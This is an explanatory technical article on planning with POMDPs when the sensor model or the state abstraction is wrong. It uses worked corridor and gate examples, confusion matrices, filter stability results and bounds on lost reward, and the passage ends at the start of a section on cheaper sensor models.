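# Planning under partial observability when the abstract model and the perception system are wrong

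## Planning with beliefs, and three ways a plan can be misled

Planning under partial observability means choosing actions when the state of the world is hidden and only imperfect readings of it are available. For example, a car at a junction must infer from a camera image and street noise whether an ambulance is coming. The standard mathematical model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A planner that uses a POMDP assigns a probability to every possible state, updates those probabilities after each reading, and uses them to choose its actions.

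The theory takes the model's probabilities as given, but in practice engineers can only approximate them, for two reasons. The model leaves out most of the detail of the world, and the readings often come from an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to a category and sometimes picks the wrong one. Both kinds of error affect the planner's probabilities and therefore its actions, so a plan that is optimal under the model can perform badly in the world. A small example shows how.

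### A corridor, a detector and a belief

A robot stands at the entrance to a corridor that is equally likely to be clear or blocked. Entering gives a reward of +10 if the corridor is clear and −100 if it is blocked. Leaving gives a reward of 0. The robot can also look, with a reward of −1 each time, and a detector then returns the reading "clear" or "blocked". The designer assumes that each reading is right 90% of the time, whether the corridor is clear or blocked.

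These facts make up a complete POMDP. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual components: a set of states (here, clear and blocked), a set of actions (here, enter, leave and look), the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, a reward for each state and action, the probability $O(z \mid s)$ of receiving reading $z$ in state $s$, and a starting distribution over states. Most POMDPs also have a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, but the corridor task is short enough not to need one. Its transitions are trivial because looking does not move the obstacle.

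The robot never observes the state, only its own actions and readings. It summarises them in a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything so far. The rule that updates the belief is the filter, and normally it is Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s')\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(z \mid s'')\,\sum_s T(s'' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

The filter updates the belief in three steps. First, it applies the transition probabilities to the old belief to account for the action's effects. Next, it multiplies each state's probability by the probability of getting the actual reading in that state. Finally, it divides the results by their total so that the probabilities add up to one.

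In the corridor only the multiplication matters, and it is easier to follow in odds. A "clear" reading has probability 0.9 in a clear corridor and 0.1 in a blocked one, so it multiplies the odds of "clear" by nine, and a "blocked" reading divides them by nine. Opposite readings cancel, so the belief depends only on the lead, which is the number of "clear" readings minus the number of "blocked" ones. A lead of one gives odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability that the corridor is clear, and a lead of two gives 81 to 1, or 98.8%.

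A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each belief, and its value is the total reward it earns on average. Many working systems skip the belief and use a certainty-equivalent policy, which treats the best guess as the true state. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) illustrates the risk with a kitchen robot whose vision model gives a 60% probability that the top shelf is clear and 95% for the bottom shelf. A robot that rounds both to "yes" may put the milk on the top shelf and knock a hidden jar to the floor. The same problem arises in the corridor, where a robot that looks once and believes what it sees earns $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 100 - 1 = -1.5$ on average, which is worse than never looking.

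### The best plan and what it should earn

If the robot assigns probability $b$ to "clear", entering is worth $10b - 100(1-b) = 110b - 100$. This is positive only when $b$ exceeds 100/110, or 90.9%. One "clear" reading raises $b$ to 90%, just below this threshold, so entering is worth −1. When "clear" readings lead by two, entering is worth +8.66.

The plan that follows is to leave as soon as "blocked" readings lead by one, to enter as soon as "clear" readings lead by two, and to look again otherwise. To find its value, let $V_0$ be the value with the readings level and $V_1$ the value with "clear" one ahead. From the level position one look costs 1 and moves the lead up or down with equal probability, and moving down means leaving with nothing:

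$$V_0 = -1 + 0.5\,V_1$$

With "clear" one ahead the belief is 90%, so the next reading is "clear" with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and the robot enters. Otherwise it is back at the level position:

$$V_1 = -1 + 0.82 \times 8.66 + 0.18\,V_0 = 6.1 + 0.18\,V_0$$

Substituting gives $V_0 = 2.05/0.91 = 2.25$ and $V_1 = 6.51$.

Checking each decision confirms that no other plan does better. When "blocked" is one ahead, another look costs 1 and has an 18% chance of bringing the counts level, a position worth 2.25. Looking is therefore worth −0.59, and leaving, worth 0, is better. When "clear" is two ahead, another look is worth 8.48, slightly less than the 8.66 from going in at once. Looking is worth 2.25 when the counts are level and 6.51 when "clear" is one ahead, so it beats leaving in both positions.

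### Where the 90% comes from

For a classifier, the usual source of observation probabilities is the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often inputs of each true class receive each label. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) give one for TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from a taxiway's centre line and its heading error, the angle between its heading and that line. They grouped the heading error into three classes, coded 0, 1 and 2, and counted the labels on 11,108 test images. Dividing each count by its row total gives the observation model, shown here in brackets.

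| True class | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| 1 | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0.000) |
| 2 | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

The overall accuracy of 70% is of little use to a filter because it averages over rows that range from 52% to 96%. It also matters whether the counts are divided by row totals or column totals. Of the 5,583 images that received label 0, 85% truly belonged to class 0. That figure depends on how common each class was among the test images, so it should not be read as the belief after seeing a 0. If the three classes had been equally common, the same network would have given 62%. Row-normalising keeps the detector's behaviour separate from the frequency of the states, and the filter then supplies the frequency from its current belief.

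The zero in the middle row may be too low. A filter that treats it as exact will rule out class 1 after a single label 2, just because a sample of 2,101 images contained no such mistake. If the true error rate were one in a thousand, a sample of that size would still contain no mistakes about one time in eight.

Some planners use the network's probabilities instead of its labels. Schäfers and colleagues do this, and they point out that a network's confidence scores often differ from its actual chance of being right. They rescale the scores after training to narrow the gap.

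The states, transitions, rewards and observation model make up the planning model, the approximate POMDP that the planner and its filter use. The true system is whatever generates the states and the readings. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system as a loop. A sensor turns the state and the current environmental conditions into an image, a network turns the image into an estimate, a policy turns the estimate into an action, and the dynamics turn the action into a new state. A confusion matrix replaces the sensor, the environment and the network with one small table.

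The states in the table are simplifications too. An abstraction is a map that merges many detailed states into one abstract state, with averaged transitions and rewards. For example, "clear" covers every arrangement of floor, lighting and furniture that lets a robot through. The corridor plan is a nominal policy, which means it was computed as if the planning model were exact. Its value of +2.25 was calculated from that model. Its value in a real corridor depends on the true system, and can differ from +2.25 in at least three ways.

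### Wrong rates

Suppose that the detector is right only 75% of the time, and that the robot still runs the plan made for 90%. It is easiest to work out the result for a general accuracy $q$. In a clear corridor, two "clear" readings in a row (probability $q^2$) lead to entry, a "clear" followed by a "blocked" (probability $q(1-q)$) puts the robot back where it started, and a first reading of "blocked" makes it leave. Summing over the restarts, it enters a clear corridor with probability $q^2/(1-q(1-q))$. For a blocked corridor the numerator becomes $(1-q)^2$. Averaged over the two states, each round takes 1.5 looks, so the value is

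$$V(q) = \frac{5q^2 - 50(1-q)^2 - 1.5}{1 - q(1-q)}$$

At $q = 0.9$ this is $(4.05 - 0.5 - 1.5)/0.91 = 2.25$, which matches the earlier figure. At $q = 0.75$ it is $(2.81 - 3.13 - 1.5)/0.8125 = -2.23$. The plan's value becomes negative once the accuracy drops below about 81%, only nine points under the assumed rate.

The error makes the belief overconfident. By the time the robot enters, the filter has multiplied the odds that the space is clear by nine twice, which puts the belief at 98.8% clear. Each reading justified only a factor of three, so the correct odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. The belief implies a collision on one entry in 82, but the robot hits an obstacle on one in ten. Azran and Keren distinguish the probability that a belief assigns to a set of states from the chance that the true state is in that set. The two are equal only if the belief is well calibrated.

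A poor detector does much less harm when the designer knows its error rates than when the designer has them wrong. A planner given the true figure of 75% would not look at all. The best plan that involves looking waits for a lead of four before entering and is worth −0.37, so the robot leaves at once and earns 0. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* gives a more realistic example of a bad detector with known rates. The 2026 paper concerns a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside a physical system and tracks its condition. Its observation model comes from the confusion matrix of a fault decoder, which recognises sensor drift about 99.6% of the time but labels a noisy sensor "nominal" in roughly 79% of cases. The filter's model includes this error rate, so it treats "nominal" as weak evidence. As a result, uncertainty persists and repairs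 come late, but the filter does not become falsely confident.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) separates two kinds of change between the laboratory and the field, only one of which can make the observation rates wrong. A new control policy may take the agent to different states from those in the test data, but this does not harm a row-normalised observation model, because each row already conditions on the state. In the corridor example, a delivery route with more blocked corridors would require a new starting belief, but the 90% rate would stay the same. A change of camera, lighting or building may alter the rows themselves, and the filter then uses the wrong rates.

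Small samples produce the same result even when the world has not changed. Suppose the 90% came from 18 correct readings out of 20. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard and rather cautious confidence interval for a proportion that Scarbro and Mangal also use, then runs from 68% to 99%. An accuracy of 75% is well inside it. With 180 correct readings out of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%, and the corridor plan is profitable at every accuracy in that range.

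One response is to let the filter learn the rates as it goes. *Markov Decision Processes with Noisy State Observation* (2023) describes a Bayesian method that maintains two distributions, one over the current state and one over the unknown confusion matrix, and updates both after each reading. If the corridor robot thought accuracies of 90% and 75% equally likely, two "clear" readings would give a belief of

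$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.5625}{0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5 \times 0.625} = 95\%$$

instead of 98.8%. That is a more honest number, though it is only as good as the list of accuracies the designer thought to include.

### Repeated mistakes

Now suppose the detector really is 90% accurate, in both states and at every look, so the confusion matrix is exactly right. The only change is that each later look repeats the first reading, because neither the robot nor the scene moves and whatever caused an error the first time causes it again.

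Half the time the first reading is "blocked", and the robot leaves after one look. Otherwise it reads "clear", looks again, reads "clear" again and enters, having paid for two looks. The value is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 100 - 1.5 = -2.00$$

The second look gave the robot no new information, so the filter has counted one piece of evidence twice. The belief at entry is again 98.8%, while the true probability is again 90%.

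The form of Bayes' rule given above multiplies by $O(z \mid s)$ at each step, which assumes that readings are independent given the state. A confusion matrix can't be used to test this assumption, because it records only how often the detector errs on single images. A detector whose errors are scattered at random can have the same matrix as one whose errors come in long runs, so even a correct matrix is not enough when errors are dependent.

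Even partial repetition can hurt the plan. If each look after the first copies the previous reading half the time and gives a fresh one otherwise, each reading is still right 90% of the time. But the plan's value falls from +2.25 to almost exactly zero, and the corridor is clear on 94% of entries.

Roboticists have long known about this problem. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, built a robot that searched buildings for doors and signs. They argued that its readings were independent only given both the object and the surrounding environment. If a model conditions only on the object, the environment remains a common cause of the readings. In principle, the designer can add that cause to the state. The corridor would then have four states, because it can be clear or blocked and the detector can be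 fooled there or not, and an ordinary Bayes filter would correctly give the second look no weight. Doing this for a real scene would require modelling everything that affects the image, which Velez and colleagues considered intractable.

Their substitute is a mixture in which the new reading is independent of the earlier ones with probability $\alpha$ and depends on them with probability $1-\alpha$. In the simpler of their two versions, the dependent reading copies the one from the nearest earlier viewpoint. The value of $\alpha$ grows in proportion to the distance from that viewpoint and reaches 1 at three metres, a distance they chose empirically for their door detector. With those settings, a second look from the same spot would leave the corridor robot's belief at 90%, while a look from three metres away would raise it to 98.8%. This gives the planner a reason to move before looking again,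 which the independent model cannot do.

Velez and colleagues compared their correlation-aware planner in simulation with RTBSS, an online POMDP planner that treated readings as independent. Over 20 runs in a scene with two text signs and two decoys, 93% of the objects their planner accepted were real, and it found 72% of the real ones. The figures for RTBSS were 54% and 43%. RTBSS took shorter paths, which they attribute to overconfident beliefs. The results were less clear in the other scenes: with a single sign, the two planners differed by less than the statistical noise, and with four doors, RTBSS accepted fewer false objects but missed more real ones. Other differences also affect the comparison, since RTBSS planned on a coarse 2.5-metre grid and the simulator drew its detections from the learned observation model, which presumably favours the planner that shares it. The runs are therefore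 good evidence that the effect can be large, but weak evidence about its typical size.

Road vehicles face the same issue at higher speed. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) argues that the usual accuracy scores do not distinguish short gaps in detection from long ones. In the paper's simulations, an object switches between "detected" and "missed" according to a two-state Markov chain. The chain has two settings, the long-run share of time in each state and the average length of a stay. A confusion matrix reflects only the share.

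The chance of a long run of misses depends heavily on how persistent misses are. Suppose a detector runs at ten frames a second and misses a car in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the car for a full second, starting at a given frame, is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If misses come in stretches that last one second on average, the chance is $0.1 \times 0.9^9$, or 3.9%. *PEM* (2023), which also models detection as a Markov chain, fits a separate transition matrix for each set of external conditions, so both the frequency and the persistence of misses can vary with those conditions.

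Safety often depends on runs of perception errors. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) sets out how to argue that a perception component is safe enough for an automated car, and it defines hazards as patterns of misperception over a whole stretch of driving. In its example, a car waiting to turn left fails to register an oncoming vehicle. Missing the vehicle in a single frame may be harmless, but missing it over several frames sends the car into its path.

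Errors can also be dependent within a single image, since glare that causes one wrong answer may well cause another. Azran and Keren build a belief over whole scenes by multiplying the probabilities of separate facts, such as "the shelf is clear" and "the fridge is open", as if errors about them were independent. They write that this assumption is likely violated in practice and test how sensitive their method is to it. The digital-twin decoder may have a similar problem over time. It is a Viterbi decoder, which picks the most probable sequence of conditions as a whole, so a mistake about one moment will tend to extend to the next. A filter that treats its labels as separate readings therefore risks counting the same evidence more than once.

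### Merged states

The last error does not involve the detector. Its accuracy is 90%, its looks are independent, and a 98.8% belief that the corridor is clear is right 98.8% of the time. But the state "clear" includes both dry and icy floors. Entering a dry corridor gives a reward of +10, while entering an icy one gives −20 because the robot slides and damages its load. The detector reports obstacles and does not distinguish ice from dry concrete.

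In the designer's logs, 5% of the clear corridors are icy, so the abstract state "clear" gets the average reward $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 20 = 8.5$. Entering at a belief of 98.8% is then worth $0.988 \times 8.5 - 0.012 \times 100$, about +7.2. The optimal plan is the same as before, with a planned value of +1.59. In service, 30% of the clear corridors are icy. The average reward for "clear" falls to $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$, and entering at the same belief is worth $0.988 \times 1 - 0.012 \times 100$, about −0.2. Including its looks, the plan now loses 1.75 per corridor. It would break even if 17% of the clear corridors were icy.

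A more accurate obstacle detector would not fix this. The averaged reward was correct for the logs but wrong for the building, because an average over merged states depends on how often each state occurs, and the policy can change those frequencies. If the robot's new route runs past a loading bay, for example, it will encounter ice more often than it did in the logs.

Merging can corrupt the observation model as well as the rewards. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, studied an emergency-braking system that detects an obstacle more reliably as the car gets closer. They divided the distance into bins to analyse the system, and stress that a bin's estimated detection rate is only an average over the distances in it. In their synthetic detector, the probability of detection is 73% at 25 metres and 27% at 45 metres. A single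 bin across that range would have a rate of about 50%, which is too pessimistic at the near end and too optimistic at the far end, where early braking would help most. When they built models from bin averages with only ordinary confidence intervals, the predicted range of safety probabilities contained the true value only if the bins were very small.

Other researchers assume that this difficulty does not arise, and some say so explicitly. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) acknowledges that modelling perception over discretised states can introduce inaccuracies. It avoids them by assuming that the distribution of estimates depends only on the current environmental condition and the discrete state. In the corridor example, this means assuming that differences within the "clear" state do not affect the detector.

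Repeated mistakes are closely related to merged states. The two-state corridor model merges two detailed states, "detector fooled here" and "detector not fooled here", and this makes the looks dependent on each other. The errors still affect the robot's experience differently, as the figures for the same plan in four versions of the corridor show.

| True system | Enters if clear | Enters if blocked | Average looks | Value | Clear at entry | Two looks agree |
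|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first planned | 89.0% | 1.1% | 1.65 | +2.25 | 98.8% | 82% |
| Accuracy 75% | 69.2% | 7.7% | 1.85 | −2.23 | 90.0% | 62.5% |
| Looks repeat | 90.0% | 10.0% | 1.50 | −2.00 | 90.0% | 100% |
| 30% ice | 89.0% | 1.1% | 1.65 | −1.75 | 98.8% | 82% |

In each of the three bad cases, a planner with the right model would leave at once and earn 0, so the whole loss comes from trusting the planning model. The last column suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the true state. If the planning model is right, two successive looks agree 82% of the time. Much lower agreement suggests wrong rates, and much higher agreement suggests repetition. But the test can easily miss errors. A detector with 75% accuracy that copies its previous reading about half the time also agrees with itself 82% of the time, and ice doesn't affect the readings. Labelled images reveal wrong rates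 and labelled sequences reveal repetition, but only a record of what happened after entry reveals the ice.

The two-state corridor shows that such losses are possible, but judging how common they are takes other evidence. Theorems bound the loss from a wrong sensor model, a wrong transition model or a coarse abstraction for every system that meets their assumptions, and work on robust planning and safety guarantees builds on the same mathematics. Simulations with real image classifiers show how often particular planners fail, and how much shields that block risky actions help, in worlds where the experimenter knows the true state. Model checking uses measured confusion matrices to compute the failure probability of a finished policy, but the calculation ignores any dependence that the matrices leave out. Records of aircraft and road vehicles in service come from the true system, but a single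 accident rarely shows which of these errors caused it.

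## What theorems say about a wrong sensor or transition model

A filter computes each belief from the previous one, so an error at one step affects every later belief. Some theorems give conditions under which these errors fade. If the errors accumulated instead, even a slightly wrong model would eventually ruin a long run. Other theorems put an upper limit on how much reward an agent can lose by using a wrong model.

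### Why a changing state forgets errors

Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, studied programs that monitor systems with too many variables to maintain an exact belief. After each update, the program replaces its belief with a simpler one, for example by treating the variables as independent. Each replacement adds a small error, and they asked whether the total error stays bounded.

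They measured the error by relative entropy. If $b$ is the correct belief and $\hat b$ the approximate one, this is

$$D(b\,\|\,\hat b) = \sum_s b(s)\,\ln\frac{b(s)}{\hat b(s)}$$

It is zero when the two beliefs agree and infinite when $\hat b$ rules out a state that $b$ allows.

Suppose a camera watches a gate that is either open or shut and that switches with probability 0.1 at each step. Whatever its position now, the gate will be open at the next step with probability at least 0.1 and shut with probability at least 0.1. A 20% share of the probability therefore ends up in the same place from either starting state. Boyen and Koller call this share the minimal mixing rate. In general it is the overlap between the next-state distributions of the two starting states that overlap least:

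$$m = \min_{s_1,s_2} \sum_{s'} \min\{T(s' \mid s_1),\, T(s' \mid s_2)\}$$

The proof splits each transition into two parts. With probability $m$ the state moves in a way that makes the two beliefs agree, and with probability $1-m$ their disagreement can remain. One transition therefore multiplies the relative entropy by at most $1-m$, which is 0.8 for the gate.

The reading that follows can temporarily increase the error. Suppose the correct belief gives "open" 90%, the approximate belief gives it 95%, and the detector is right 90% of the time. A "shut" reading lowers the two beliefs in "open" to 50% and 68%, and the relative entropy rises from 0.021 to 0.068. An "open" reading raises them to 98.8% and 99.4%, and the relative entropy falls to 0.003. But "shut" comes up only 18% of the time, so the average relative entropy after the reading is 0.014, lower than before. This holds in general,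 and Boyen and Koller use it: a reading never raises the relative entropy on average. Euclidean distance lacks this property, and they point out that in some systems every possible reading increases that distance.

If each step adds at most $e$ of new error, the expected total obeys $E_{t+1} \le (1-m)E_t + e$. Starting from zero, the bound is a geometric series whose sum stays below $e/m$. With $m = 0.2$ and $e = 0.01$, the bound goes from 0.01 to 0.018 to 0.024 and never exceeds 0.05. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the relative entropy. The error therefore stays bounded, but a relative entropy of 0.05 still allows the two beliefs about the gate to differ by up to 16 percentage points on average.

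In this setting the program knows the true model and errs only by simplifying its belief. A short calculation covers a wrong sensor model too. Let $O_s$ be the true distribution of readings in state $s$ and $\hat O_s$ the assumed one, and let $P$ and $\hat P$ be the distributions of the next reading that follow from each belief and its sensor model. Averaged over the true readings, the relative entropy after an update with the wrong model is

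$$D(b\,\|\,\hat b) + \sum_s b(s)\,D(O_s\,\|\,\hat O_s) - D(P\,\|\,\hat P)$$

The last term can only reduce the error, so each update adds at most the relative entropy between the true and assumed rows in the worst state. If the designer assumes a detector is right 93.7% of the time and the truth is 90%, each step adds about 0.01, the figure used above. If the designer assumes 90% and the truth is 75%, each step adds 0.092 and the ceiling is 0.46, which allows average differences of up to 48 points. If an assumed row contains a zero where the true row does not, as may happen in the TaxiNet table, the added error is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

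### When the state never changes

If the gate has rusted in place, the two starting states have no overlap, so $m = 0$ and the upper bound $e/m$ is infinite. The outcome then depends on whether the filter made one mistake at the start or makes the same mistake at every step.

A wrong starting belief does little lasting harm if the readings are informative and the sensor model is right. If a robot starts at 20% "open" when it should have started at 50%, its odds stay wrong by a factor of four, but each reading multiplies or divides the odds by nine. Once "open" readings outnumber "closed" ones by four, the correct belief is 99.98% and the robot's is 99.94%.

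With a wrong sensor model, more evidence can make the belief worse. Suppose low sun makes the detector report "open" for 60% of its looks at a shut gate, though it still correctly reports "open" for 90% of its looks at an open one. The designer assumes the detector is right 90% of the time in both cases. In 20 looks at the shut gate, the robot typically gets 12 "open" readings and 8 "shut" ones. Its filter then gives odds of 6,561 to 1 that the gate is open, and more looks would typically raise those odds. With the correct rates, each "open" is weak evidence and each "shut" is strong evidence, so the same 20 readings give odds of about 500 to 1 that the gate is shut.

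A gate that switches with probability 0.1 limits this damage. The filter accounts for the chance that the gate has moved, so its belief that the gate is open never exceeds 90% before a reading, and a single "shut" reading lowers that belief to 50% or less. The robot will still often be wrong, but it can't become so certain that new evidence has no effect.

Researchers use the term filter stability for the tendency of a filter to forget its starting belief. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, use a condition for it that comes from earlier work by McDonald and Yüksel. The condition combines two overlaps, both known as Dobrushin coefficients. One, $\delta(T)$, is the mixing rate of the transitions under the least favourable action. The other, $\delta(O)$, applies the same formula to the sensor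 and measures how similar its readings are in the two states that it distinguishes best. If

$$\bar\alpha = (1-\delta(T))\,(2-\delta(O)) < 1$$

then after $t$ steps the average total variation distance between the correct belief and one with a wrong start is at most $\bar\alpha^{\,t}$. The wrong start must not rule out any state that is really possible, since no later reading can revive a state with probability zero.

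The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For the gate that switches with probability 0.1 and a 90% detector, both overlaps are 0.2 and $\bar\alpha$ is $0.8 \times 1.8 = 1.44$, so the theorem does not apply. Boyen and Koller's result still applies, and it shows that the error shrinks by a fifth at each step on average. If the gate instead switches with probability 0.4, $\bar\alpha$ is 0.36, and after three steps the effect of any permitted wrong initial belief is below 5 percentage points.

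A better detector has a smaller $\delta(O)$, which makes this condition harder to meet. Yet good readings also help correct a bad start, as the rusted gate showed, and observability conditions capture this benefit. They require that substantially different beliefs lead to substantially different distributions of readings. For a 90% detector, two beliefs that differ by 10 percentage points about the gate predict reading probabilities that differ by 8 points. In 2022 Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi proved filter stability under a condition of this type, with no restriction on the transitions, so their result covers hidden states that never change. It shows that the effect of the starting belief fades when the filter has the right model, but it does not protect a robot whose assumed rates are wrong at every step. Neither type of condition holds when the state never changes and the readings carry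 no information. Demirci and colleagues give this as an example in which every belief stays exactly where it started.

### From model error to lost reward

A wrong belief matters only if it changes the robot's reward. The standard bound on the lost reward does not require filter stability. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discount factor is $\gamma$, and the true system and the planning model start from the same belief. Suppose also that, for every state and action, their joint distributions over the next state and reading differ by at most $e$ in total variation distance. The transition error plus the sensor model error is a valid choice of $e$.

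Run the same policy in both and let them share their random draws as far as possible. While the two runs agree, they face the same state, action and history, so the next state and reading can be drawn to match with probability at least $1-e$. The chance that the runs have separated by step $t$ is therefore at most $te$. Once they separate, the difference in reward is at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

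$$\left|V^{\pi}_{\text{true}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{model}}\right| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, t e \;=\; \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

A planner cares more about how much it loses by optimising the wrong model. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true system and $\hat\pi$ the best for the planning model. The loss splits into three differences:

$$V^{\pi^*}_{\text{true}} - V^{\hat\pi}_{\text{true}} = \left(V^{\pi^*}_{\text{true}} - V^{\pi^*}_{\text{model}}\right) + \left(V^{\pi^*}_{\text{model}} - V^{\hat\pi}_{\text{model}}\right) + \left(V^{\hat\pi}_{\text{model}} - V^{\hat\pi}_{\text{true}}\right)$$

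The middle difference cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the planning model. The other two differences are each at most $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the loss is at most $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)^2$.

The argument holds when the filter is wrong as well as the plan. A filter is a fixed calculation on past actions and readings, so the filter and the plan together form one rule that maps histories to actions, and the argument applies to any such rule. It therefore holds even for the rusted gate, where the error in the belief can grow without limit.

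For $\gamma = 0.95$, the largest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$. With $e = 0.01$, the predicted and true values of a policy differ by at most 3.8, and the loss from optimising the wrong model is at most 7.6, or 38% of the largest possible value. With $e = 0.15$, these bounds are 57 and 114, which are uninformative because they exceed 20. The bound on the loss becomes uninformative once $e$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, or 2.6%. Planning further ahead requires an even more accurate model, since this threshold falls to about 0.5% for $\gamma = 0.99$.

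Some of this looseness comes from a shortcut in the algebra. The chance of separation by step $t$ is really at most $1-(1-e)^t$, and using this in the sum lowers the bound on the value difference to

$$\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma e)}$$

For $e = 0.01$ this is 3.2, and for $e = 0.15$ it is 14.8. Doubling the second figure still gives more than 20.

No general bound can improve on this formula, because some systems reach it. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards. In the model it never breaks, but in reality it has a 1% chance of breaking after each step. Its value is 20 in the model and 16.8 in reality. The bound has to cover cases like this, where one small deviation ruins everything after it. It is loose for most practical systems because they recover from many of their mistakes or can only make a few. In the corridor, for example, the same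 reasoning allows a 15-point error in the detector's accuracy to change the plan's value by 27, but the actual change was 4.5.

### Bounds for systems that recover

Demirci and colleagues obtain tighter bounds over long runs by assuming that the system forgets. They study the filter kernel, which gives the probability distribution of the next belief for each current belief and action. The next belief is uncertain because it depends on a reading the planner does not yet have. If the kernel is nearly right, planning over beliefs is like solving an ordinary decision problem with slightly wrong transition probabilities, for which robustness results already exist.

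Their first theorem bounds the error in the kernel without assumptions about the models. Let $e_T$ and $e_O$ be the largest total variation errors in the transition and sensor models, on a scale from 0 to 1 (theirs runs from 0 to 2). Then the distance between the true and approximate kernels is at most $4(e_T + e_O)$. This distance is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two kernels, over all functions of the belief whose maximum absolute value and Lipschitz constant sum to at most one.

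The error can't shrink faster than in proportion to $e_O$, as the example of a rusted gate shows. If the belief starts at 50%, one reading from a detector that is 90% accurate moves it to 90% or 10%, while one from a detector that is 75% accurate moves it to 75% or 25%. After either reading, the belief is off by 15 points, equal to the error in the sensor model.

Demirci and colleagues prove that total variation, a demanding measure of sensor error, cannot be replaced by a measure that ignores small shifts in the readings. In their counterexample, the true sensor returns a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 whatever the state, so its readings are useless. The assumed sensor divides the same range into very thin stripes and returns a number from the even stripes in one state and from the odd stripes in the other. Moving each reading very slightly turns one sensor into the other, yet a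 planner using the assumed sensor assigns probability 1 to one state after a single reading.

The requirements on the transition model are looser. If a model puts a robot one millimetre from where it really goes, the total variation error is at its maximum, since the two positions are different points. The Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, is only one millimetre. Demirci and colleagues show that it can replace total variation for the transitions as long as the probabilities of the sensor readings change gradually with the state. A sensor with a sharp threshold doesn't meet this condition, because its reading can change when the robot moves a tiny distance across the threshold. The result matters most for models that round continuous positions to a grid, which is a form of merging states.

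To get from kernels to rewards, they need more assumptions. The state space must be bounded and closed, the costs must be bounded and change gradually with the state, and similar states must lead to similar distributions over next states. The decisive quantity is a coefficient $K$, which limits how far one step can spread two beliefs apart. One version is

$$K = (1-\delta(T))\,(3-2\delta(O))$$

With a discount factor, the theorems require $\gamma K < 1$. For guarantees on the long-run average they require $K < 1$.

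A controller can use a policy from an approximate model in two ways. In the first, it has the true model and uses it for the filter, so only the plan is approximate. In the second, it uses the approximate model for both filtering and planning, as a robot with a learned model normally would. Each update then adds a new error $\varepsilon$ to the belief, and the expected error obeys $E_{t+1} \le K E_t + \varepsilon$. In the long run, the expected error is at most $\varepsilon/(1-K)$, which has the same form as Boyen and Koller's $e/m$. The loss of reward is again at most a constant times the sum of the transition and sensor errors, but the constant is larger than when the filter uses the true model.

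In the gate example, $K$ is 2.08 when the gate switches with probability 0.1 and the detector is right 90% of the time. The discounted results then apply only if $\gamma$ is below 0.48, which means the planner barely looks two steps ahead. If the gate instead switches with probability 0.4, $K$ is 0.52 and all the results apply. Suppose a robot earns 1 at each step if it acts correctly on the gate's position and 0 otherwise, and the designer assumes the detector's accuracy is 91% when it is really 90%. The bound for a controller with a wrong filter then limits the average loss to about 0.39 per step, however long the robot runs. The general bound from the previous section gives no such limit, because it becomes vacuous as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

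The actual loss in this example is zero. Because the gate switches so often, the filter's prediction always lies between 40% and 60%, and a single reading outweighs it. The robot therefore acts on the latest reading whether it assumes the sensor is 90% or 91% accurate. If it assumed 90% and the truth were 75%, it would still act the same way and lose nothing compared with the best policy, but it would expect to be right 90% of the time and be right only 75% of the time. A wrong model can thus produce the best plan and still give a badly wrong forecast of how well that plan will work, so a small loss isn't enough for a designer who needs the forecast itself, for example to decide whether a robot is safe enough to deploy.

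### Planning with a cheaper sensor model

So far the planning model has been wrong because the designer had no better one, but sometimes a designer has a good sensor model and uses a less accurate one for speed. A planner that looks ahead has to simulate thousands of possible readings, and if each one requires running a large neural network, the robot can't plan in real time.

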